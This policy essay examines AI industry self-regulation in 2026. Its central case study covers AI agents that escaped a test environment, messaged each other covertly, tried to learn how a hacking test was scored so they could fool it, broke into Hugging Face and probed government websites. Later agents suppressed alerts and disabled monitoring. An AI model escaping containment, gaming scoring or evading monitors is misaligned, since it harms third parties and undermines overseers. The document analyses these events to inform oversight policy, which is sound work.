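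The promise to pause most resembles a strict statute, but the record contains no good test of it. A company breaks it only by going ahead with a model that exceeds the company's own threshold and lacks adequate safeguards. The company sets the threshold, judges whether the model has crossed it, and can revise the policy before going ahead. A count of broken promises would leave out those that companies withdrew before breaking them, and so would make the companies look more reliable than they are.

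In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, their support depends on other well-resourced developers, including those in China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of them offered to go first or specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide, so a company can keep a promise like this for years without doing anything.

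The first deadlines in the White House Accord belong near the top of the table. If all six companies have hired an auditor by 31 December 2026, they will have kept a promise that costs very little compared with their revenue. The companies would be better tested if an auditor found a serious fault in a model's safeguards a week before its launch, while a competitor was about to release a similar model.

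## What followed when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is software that uses a model to carry out long tasks with little human direction.) Congress had passed no law on how a developer should handle such an accident, so the following months are a fairly good example of oversight without such a law.

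### From the first signs to disclosure

The agents were taking a very difficult hacking test, and many of them tried to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in training runs in May, when agents meant to work alone found ways to message each other and reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the messages, so staff fixed the immediate faults and restarted the tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack on Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July and that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed.

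| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | How, and under what duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | They saw it themselves; only company procedures applied |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in | Its own security team found and stopped the attack |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face had suffered an attack | Hugging Face announced it |
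| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security staff | OpenAI's agents were responsible | A company alarm led to an investigation |
| 21 July | Hugging Face and the public | The same | OpenAI told them; no American law on frontier AI appears to have required it |
| 26 August | The public | How the agents behaved, and which signs OpenAI had missed | OpenAI and outside researchers published reports by agreement |
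| 25 September | The public | Agents had also used government websites in unexpected ways | OpenAI and an independent lab each announced findings |
| By 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI had counted more than 80 losses of control | A state investigation with the power to issue subpoenas |

OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days after its alarm. California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report the incidents it covers, but state officials thought it did not cover this one. OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act, although Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model OpenAI blamed.

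By 21 July, however, staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was reconstructing it, and might well have traced it to OpenAI on its own.

The more damaging delay came earlier, in the six weeks or so between the sightings in late May and the attack. If the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting a loss of control had been in force, officials might have heard about the escapes in early June. This assumes the team would have recognised a reportable incident, which is doubtful because OpenAI says it did not yet understand the significance of what the agents were doing. But a company that faces penalties for late reports has good reason to get such observations to someone who can judge them.

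### What staff had warned about

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times report in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures.

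OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. He added that OpenAI had recognised that it needed to improve faster.

OpenAI's own findings support the employees' main point. The company already had systems that monitored models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

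No frontier AI law required the executives to act on the emails or share them outside the company. The employees could have contacted the state, but SB 53's special whistleblower protection may not have covered them.

Other staff criticised OpenAI in the autumn. David Robinson, who helped draft its risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, resigned and wrote that the company rushed from one launch to the next without enough caution, according to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). Three dismissed employees alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. If the three are right, such punishment would also make work harder for outside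 investigators, who depend on staff feeling free to talk.

### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of these agents ran on a research model OpenAI never meant to release. The report attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model with a public version.

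METR also corrected part of OpenAI's first account of 21 July, in which OpenAI (2026) said the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. Locking away the solutions would not have removed that incentive.

OpenAI gave the researchers fairly generous access once they arrived. It invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data, and they saw around 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR judged that it had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted.

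But OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions, all about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how good OpenAI's safeguards had been, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, or whether its planned fixes would work. The researchers could not run the main model themselves. They also had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack.

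METR acknowledged that its researchers worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stood by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones, ideally by independent researchers. Companies can currently decline to do either.

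### Other companies and government websites

Several of OpenAI's competitors made similar disclosures in the days and weeks after 21 July. Anthropic reported the four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, and Meta and Google disclosed that models had got out of test environments. The Decoder noted that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's example encouraged the others, but a competitor that had found something similar could now disclose it with less damage to its reputation.

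On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company found the agents had reached only public information. The same day Transluce, a research lab, announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. The department found no sign that the attempt had any effect.

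Transluce also found rogue activity aimed at other federal agencies and state websites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Former officials had warned in August that agents might intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

Transluce worked from data on the open web, so it did not need OpenAI's permission. Its method is a useful check on a company's account, but only where agents leave public traces. Nobody could use it to find activity that stayed inside OpenAI's own network, such as the messages that agents left there for each other in May.

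### The consequences OpenAI chose

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model most responsible for the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the newest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. When it published its report on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, though some research had begun to resume. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must now pause the activity that triggered it.

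OpenAI also announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). The summary of 杨's report describes the release as paused, which leaves some doubt about whether the decision was final. Either way, OpenAI remained free to release a later version.

OpenAI's pause is some of the best evidence that a company will accept losses for safety without a legal order. OpenAI described the cost and the research delays as significant, and companies had generally avoided firm promises to pause. But the pause came after a public accident, and the executives who had received the staff warnings were unwilling to slow the tests when only the company knew about the problem.

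OpenAI also decides when the pause ends and whether the fixes are good enough. In early October it reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That is worrying because OpenAI's main remedy is more monitoring, although it did at least disclose the result.

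### Federal powers that fit poorly

The federal government reviewed GPT-5.6 shortly before the attack and approved its general release on 8 July. That evening, agents in OpenAI's test environment set up the message board they later used to coordinate the attack. Most of the danger came from a research model that nobody planned to sell, so a longer or stricter review of GPT-5.6 would probably not have prevented the attack.

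The Accord was partly a response to the intrusions, but it sets no penalty for past ones or for future ones.

No existing federal power was designed for an escaped agent, though Trump had insisted that those powers were enough. Hacking charges would be difficult because there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission would have to show that a developer made a misleading safety claim, which an escape alone does not prove. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, would do little about a model that its developer has already locked away.

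Officials can also choose not to use these powers. Congress has not required any agency to investigate when a frontier model escapes, or specified what an investigating agency could demand.

### California and Florida go to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had some influence over OpenAI before the attack through a binding agreement he made with the company in 2025. It required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, apparently the same body, oversaw the company's review of the attack, so even this part of the response was not entirely voluntary.

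Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November uses the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, OpenAI disclosed about a third of the cases at most. The undisclosed cases may have been minor, or OpenAI may still have been reviewing them. But officials learned the larger number through a state investigation, not from the company's public reports.

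The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, any profits OpenAI made from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends heavily on what a judge counts as one violation:

- If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.
- If each of one million Californians who relied on a misleading safety claim counted instead, the ceiling would be 1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion.

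The second method is closer to how courts sometimes treat false advertising, though judges have wide discretion and can set much smaller amounts. On these figures, the state appears to have more financial leverage over what OpenAI told the public than over the escapes.

The nuisance claim could matter more for future safety, because a judge who accepted it could order changes to how OpenAI tests models. It is also less certain to succeed. California courts accepted such a claim against lead paint makers, but a judge rejected one against opioid makers in 2021.

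Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, independently supported part of this claim, arguing that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already pointed to models capable of such an attack. But a company can know that its model can hack without expecting it to attack a third party unprompted. The escapes OpenAI's staff saw in May are stronger evidence for Bonta's claim.

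Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google partly support that objection, which is also a good argument for a general statute that would put the same duties on all the labs.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack, mainly over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users. His office accused the company of hiding risks and suppressing safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). On 28 September he went further and asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. He cited the intrusions into outside servers and government websites (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General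 seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

An order like that would give one state judge a role like that of a licensing authority for OpenAI. The judge would have to decide, without a statutory standard or technical staff, which guardrails were adequate, and OpenAI's competitors could carry on as before. People who oppose a federal licensing office should probably oppose such an order even more.

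### Private lawsuits

Nonprofits including Public Citizen also filed suit in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two other developers, Claims Journal reported. They asked the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. Like Bonta, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and they also cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A halt would be a drastic remedy under a consumer protection law, and judges may well think the decision belongs to a legislature.

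A victim's lawsuit for damages is a more conventional form of oversight. It can force a company to hand over documents, and people with small individual losses can combine their claims in a class action. But the known harm to Hugging Face was modest. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and the platform found no effect on its other customer-facing models and data. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). That sum may be far more than a court would award for the datasets.

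Liability works poorly for near misses. Suppose that one escape in a hundred causes $50 billion of damage and the other 99 cause almost none. Each escape carries an expected harm of $500 million, but the company will usually pay very little. Owing the full $50 billion after the rare disaster would in theory make up for this, but if the company could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, its expected bill per escape would be $100 million, a fifth of the expected harm. A duty to report and fix near misses would apply in all hundred cases.

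### Whether the response worked

Supporters of the present arrangement can reasonably cite these events. OpenAI identified its own agents, told the victim, published a long and embarrassing report, let outsiders in and paused valuable work. Its competitors also came forward. Bonta, who thought OpenAI had misled the public, sued about four months after the attack under laws that long predate frontier AI. A new statute might have made OpenAI's lawyers more cautious about publishing so much.

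Critics reply that most of this depended on OpenAI's choices, and much of the rest on California. OpenAI decided what the researchers could examine and how long to pause. Bonta could investigate because California has a broad consumer law and a well-staffed attorney general's office, and because OpenAI is based there. A developer based elsewhere might face a prosecutor with less interest in AI or less money to investigate.

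The defenders are right about the main attack, which OpenAI disclosed faster than most proposed laws would require. Their case is weaker on the smaller incidents, which test voluntary disclosure better because no victim had already announced them. If Bonta's figures are correct and the incidents are comparable, OpenAI did not disclose most of the smaller ones.

The critics have the better argument about prevention, but a statute would not necessarily have done better. SB 53 was in force throughout, yet OpenAI's staff saw agents escape in May and did not tell the state. A law would have helped only if it covered unreleased models, required companies to report escapes even if no one had yet been hurt, and gave an official the power to stop the tests.

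## What other industries show about self-regulation

AI companies have made joint safety promises for only about three years, which is a short record to judge them by. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies have regulated themselves for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Nuclear power is the best-known success. The chemical industry's programme seems not to have reduced pollution in its first twelve years, although it may have prevented accidents. Economists have also studied why companies make costly promises, and the reason depends largely on how likely a company thinks a law is.

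### Promises made under threat of a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a polluting company that negotiates with a regulator when the legislature might pass a law. If the company refuses to promise anything, the law passes with probability *p*, and complying with it would cost the company *L*. The company will therefore accept a promise that costs *V* only if *V* is no more than *p* × *L*, the expected cost of refusing.

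Suppose a statute would cost an AI developer $100 million. If the developer thinks the statute has a 40% chance of passing, it will spend up to $40 million on a promise that prevents it. If the chance falls to 5%, it will spend up to $5 million, so it might keep publishing a safety policy but stop paying for months of outside testing. If the government rules out legislation, the developer will take only the steps it would have taken anyway.

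A company can also achieve the same result at lower cost under a promise than under a statute, because it chooses its own methods. In the table, a given level of safety is assumed to cost 60% as much under a promise as under a statute.

| Chance of a statute | Most the developer would spend on a promise | What the same safety would cost under a statute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60 million | $100 million |
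| 40% | $40 million | $67 million |
| 5% | $5 million | $8 million |
| 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

With these numbers, a 60% chance of legislation could produce as much safety as the statute. A companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), found that a higher chance of legislation generally leads to a stronger agreement, and that a high enough chance can produce the ideal amount of protection, though it may not.

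For a voluntary agreement to work, the company also has to keep its promise. Glachant (2004) pointed out in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* that almost no voluntary agreements are legally binding, so a regulator can usually punish a breach only by asking for a statute later. A company that cares mostly about the near future may therefore sign just to postpone the statute. Suppose a breach was certain to bring, three years later, a statute that would cost the company $100 million. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would keep a promise that cost up to $100 million × 0.9³ = $73 million, while one that discounts them by 50% a year would keep a promise that cost up to $100 million × 0.5³ = $12.5 million.

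The published version of Glachant's paper, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, found that non-binding agreements can still be better than legislation when lobbyists have a great deal of influence over Congress and neither side discounts the future heavily. Defenders of the Accord could reasonably argue that AI lobbyists would weaken any bill so much that a promise would be better.

When several companies could prevent a statute through voluntary safety work, some will leave the work to the others. Suppose ten companies each face a 40% chance of a statute that would cost them $100 million apiece, and the industry could prevent it with safety work costing $240 million in total. If six companies share the cost, each pays $40 million, which is just worth it because it equals the expected cost of the statute. The other four pay nothing. If one of the six left, the remaining five would have to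 pay $48 million each and would give up, so all six have a reason to stay. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) reached the same general result, that part of an industry has a reason to take part even though others free-ride. If the chance of a statute fell to 5%, all ten companies together would spend at most $50 million, and there would be no agreement.

### A threat that worked on metal finishers

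There is some evidence that companies behave as the model predicts. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on waste water from factories that make and finish metal products. Two years later it launched a voluntary programme for metal finishers, with targets such as halving the metals they released to air and water. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compared 65 factories that joined the programme with 134 that did not.

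Average air emissions across the sample fell by 49% between 1995 and 2003, but by only 7% among participants, who had started from a much lower level. After accounting for other differences, Brouhle and colleagues found that the programme added little or nothing over the whole period, though participants did make more progress than other factories in its later years. The threat of regulation was correlated with large reductions in both groups, but this doesn't prove that it caused them. The threatened rule also covered water pollution, while the study measured air pollution, which often comes from the same processes. The EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule in 2003 because it expected the rule to close half of the industry's independent workshops. The threat may therefore have reduced pollution substantially even though the rule never applied to metal finishers.

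Other voluntary programmes have a mixed record, and a few seem to have reduced pollution. According to a review by Segerson (2018), *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, several scholars think such programmes work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation.

If this is right, American officials who want companies to regulate themselves should avoid suggesting that Congress will never act. Trump's and Speaker Johnson's remarks of September 2026 probably made a federal law look less likely. Developers could still face laws from the states, Europe or a later Congress. A federal law that blocked state rules without replacing them with demanding ones would remove much of that threat, which is one of developers' main reasons to honor the Accord.

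The model leaves out some motives. A developer may care about safety for its own sake or fear lawsuits. It may even want a statute because its rivals would have to obey the same rules, in which case threatening to pass one achieves nothing.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all of its roughly 180 member companies had to adopt.

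Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. The industry association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not done so by 2000. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' safety frameworks also largely let developers choose their own targets and assess their own progress.

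In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996 and came from a federal database to which factories must by law report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated the pollution expected from a facility of a given size and type, and measured how each facility's emissions changed relative to that estimate.

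Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 standard deviations a year for whole companies and 0.021 for individual facilities. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, so this is weak evidence that the programme did harm. But they found no benefit in any of their tests. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join.

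It is hard to separate a voluntary programme's effects from existing differences between the companies that join and those that don't. To do so, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but do not directly affect the plant under study. In an example from an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, but it would not by itself reduce pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana then changed, the programme would be a likely cause.

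"Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry" covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership in Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing three to four years of progress. The size of the effect depends on the method, and an earlier draft of the paper found an increase of 7 to 9% in only some of its tests of pollution relative to plant size.

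The draft also shows how a simple comparison can mislead. By its measure of air pollution relative to plant size, members improved by 11.8% a year in the 1990s and non-members by only 2.6%, a difference that a trade association could have presented as proof of success.

King and Lenox suggested that joining a safety programme could make a company pollute more because membership can hide poor performance. If outsiders cannot tell careful members from careless ones, the careless ones face less pressure to improve.

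Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method put the figure at only 0.66, which would still save $180 million a year. The difference between accidents and pollution may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If AI companies behave similarly, their promises will do more to prevent accidents that are expensive for them than dangers that fall mainly on the public.

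The industry responded to its critics in 2002 by replacing the programme's old codes with a new management system and introducing some third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an outside body. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. The certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, and a company can have one while still polluting heavily. AI auditors who check only whether a company's controls work as the company intended could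 have just as little effect.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. The companies that owned American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the same year as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. No statute or executive order required them to, which supports the argument that an industry can act faster than Congress.

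The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced nuclear staff to judge each plant against standards higher than the government's. In 1991, these reviews took place about every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO has no legal power over the companies, and its reports are private. But chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and none wants to explain a bad result to the rest. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's success to the involvement of top executives and the frankness of the private reviews.

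Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) described the change in the nuclear industry's safety standards and management as extraordinary. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. Running time is an imperfect measure of safety, though well-maintained reactors do break down less often, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was not the only reason for the improvement.

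The title of Rees's book refers to the companies' exposure to one another's mistakes. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The Price-Anderson Act also makes every reactor owner contribute to the damages if an accident anywhere in the country exhausts the responsible plant's own insurance. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and has little respect for the government's inspectors, argues that this made the companies inspect each other. He also argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership compulsory in practice.

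The industry also had a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, inspects them and fines their owners. King and Lenox recount that Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice shared its assessment of a badly run plant with the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own inspections, although in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of inspection because INPO was doing similar work. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private reports, so the public might not have learned of problems the companies knew about. A confidential arrangement for AI, such as the August framework, could easily have the same effect.

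INPO has also failed at times. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and frequent critic of the industry, pointed out that a plant has to fall below INPO's standards before it falls below the NRC's. If INPO had enforced its standards properly, it would have caught such problems before the plant broke the law.

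### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how the Accord's signatories hire their outside auditors matters a great deal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required many industrial plants to have outside pollution audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the client. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. When researchers had independent staff measure the same pollutant, the figure was 59%. Many auditors wrote down a number slightly below the limit.

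The researchers took 473 plants and randomly selected about half of them for a different system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the result.
3. Independent staff went back to some of the plants and repeated a sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

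Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. Some also audited plants in the old system and continued to report less honestly there, so the difference came from the incentives, not the people. Plants in the new system also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The researchers made all the changes to the audit system together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most.

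The six AI companies will choose and pay their auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did. Some differences favour the companies, since a well-known audit firm has a reputation to protect and a frontier developer can easily afford a thorough audit. But with only six signatories, an auditor that loses one loses a sixth of the market. The Gujarat audits were compulsory, so requiring an audit by statute does not by itself solve this problem. The FRONTIER Act would still have large developers hire their own auditors.

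The companies could adopt most of the Gujarat system without any new law. They could pay into a common fund, let an independent body assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat some of the tests on the same model. But the second team would need something definite to check. It could easily find that an auditor had misreported a model's score on a hacking test, but it would struggle to prove that a control was not "operating as intended".

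Honest reports are also useful only if they go to someone who can act on them. In Gujarat, the reports went to a state regulator that could fine or close a plant, and the largest cuts in pollution came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties. Under the Accord, reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

### How frontier AI compares

These cases suggest several conditions that help self-regulation work. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, names outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. The nuclear case suggests two more, shared losses and weak competition.

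| Condition | Nuclear power | Responsible Care before 2002 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator behind the industry | The NRC can close a plant | The EPA enforced pollution laws, but not the codes | No federal licensing; the EU can restrict access to its market |
| Impartial expert checks | Inspectors from an industry-wide body | None; companies assessed themselves | Auditors whom each company chooses and pays |
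| Shared losses from one accident | Reputation, licences and damages | Reputation | Mainly reputation |
| Weak competition | Mostly regional monopolies | No | No |
| A penalty for poor performers | Peer pressure, insurance, referral to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association never used | None in the Accord |
| A forum for revising the rules | Yes | Yes | The signatories plan regular meetings |

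A small group of companies can agree on standards and notice who is falling behind. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill noted that only 26 companies owned US nuclear plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The Accord's group is even smaller, with six signatories, but important frontier AI developers have not signed it.

It is harder to judge how much one AI company's accident hurts the others. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face damaged the whole industry's reputation, and nonprofits later sued five developers together. But California sued only OpenAI, and a competitor that looks safer may gain customers after an accident. No law makes Anthropic or Google pay for damage that OpenAI's agents cause. If Congress made developers insure one another, as it did with nuclear reactor owners, they would have a strong reason to inspect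 each other's work.

Competition would still make those inspections difficult. In the 1980s one nuclear utility could show its methods to another without losing customers, because the two sold electricity in different places. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an engineer from a rival who inspected an unreleased model might learn a lot about how to copy it. Independent groups such as METR are better suited to do the inspections, but so far they have depended on invitations from the companies.

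Outsiders also need data to judge whether self-regulation works. Researchers found that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution, but they could do so only because a federal law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the program. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI has no comparable public data on how often models escape or how well safeguards work, so if the Accord had no effect, outsiders might not find out for years. A small statute requiring companies to report these figures would therefore be useful even to people who want to rely on voluntary commitments for everything else.

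### Whether AI changes too fast for the comparison

Defenders of voluntary arrangements can reply that reactors and chemical plants are poor comparisons for AI. American reactors have used much the same basic designs for decades, and regulators can measure a toxic gas in pounds. AI models change much faster and their dangers are harder to measure, so self-regulation could be the better choice even if it did badly elsewhere.

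This is a fair reason to distrust detailed comparisons, but the speed of AI development also makes self-regulation harder. INPO had years to train inspectors and build trust among companies that expected to be running the same plants decades later. Inspectors who visited an AI developer every 17 months would miss several generations of models. A developer that believes the next two years will decide who leads the industry will care little about a law that might arrive in three years, and by Glachant's reasoning it will keep only the promises that are easy to keep.

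The Gujarat result depends much less on the technology. Auditors there misreported simple measurements that they knew how to take, because the plants that paid them wanted good results. An auditor of AI models has the same reason to please a client and could do so more easily, because judgements about a new kind of model are harder for others to check.

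## What advisory bodies can do without legal powers

A government body that tests AI models does not depend on developers' fees, unlike Gujarat's auditors, who relied on fees from the plants they inspected. But without legal powers, it needs a developer's permission to see anything the developer has not made public. The United States has several such bodies, most of them new or short of money, and Britain has a larger and more experienced one. The table compares them with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American accident investigator that also cannot make rules but has strong legal powers to investigate.

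| Body | What it can demand from a company | What it publishes | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing by law | Statements; a report is due in February 2027 | What to recommend to the president |
| President's science advisers | Nothing | Reports, including one on AI risk for the Force | What to advise |
| Ten-person board that Trump floated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
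| Commerce Department's testing centre | Nothing; developers submit models by agreement | Guidance, but no longer its reports on models | How to test the models it receives |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Nothing; developers submit models by agreement | Test results, research and accounts of its own accidents | How to test the models it receives |
| NTSB | Documents, testimony and physical evidence | Full accident reports | The probable cause of an accident |

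### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Three other officials lead it with him: FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, defence undersecretary for research Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who joined the administration to run the federal personnel office. The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members, according to Ruberry (2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

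The members adopted a charter at their first official meeting on 15 October, which Gold reported as the start of their 120 days. That gives them until 12 February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, described how they divided the work:

- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord.
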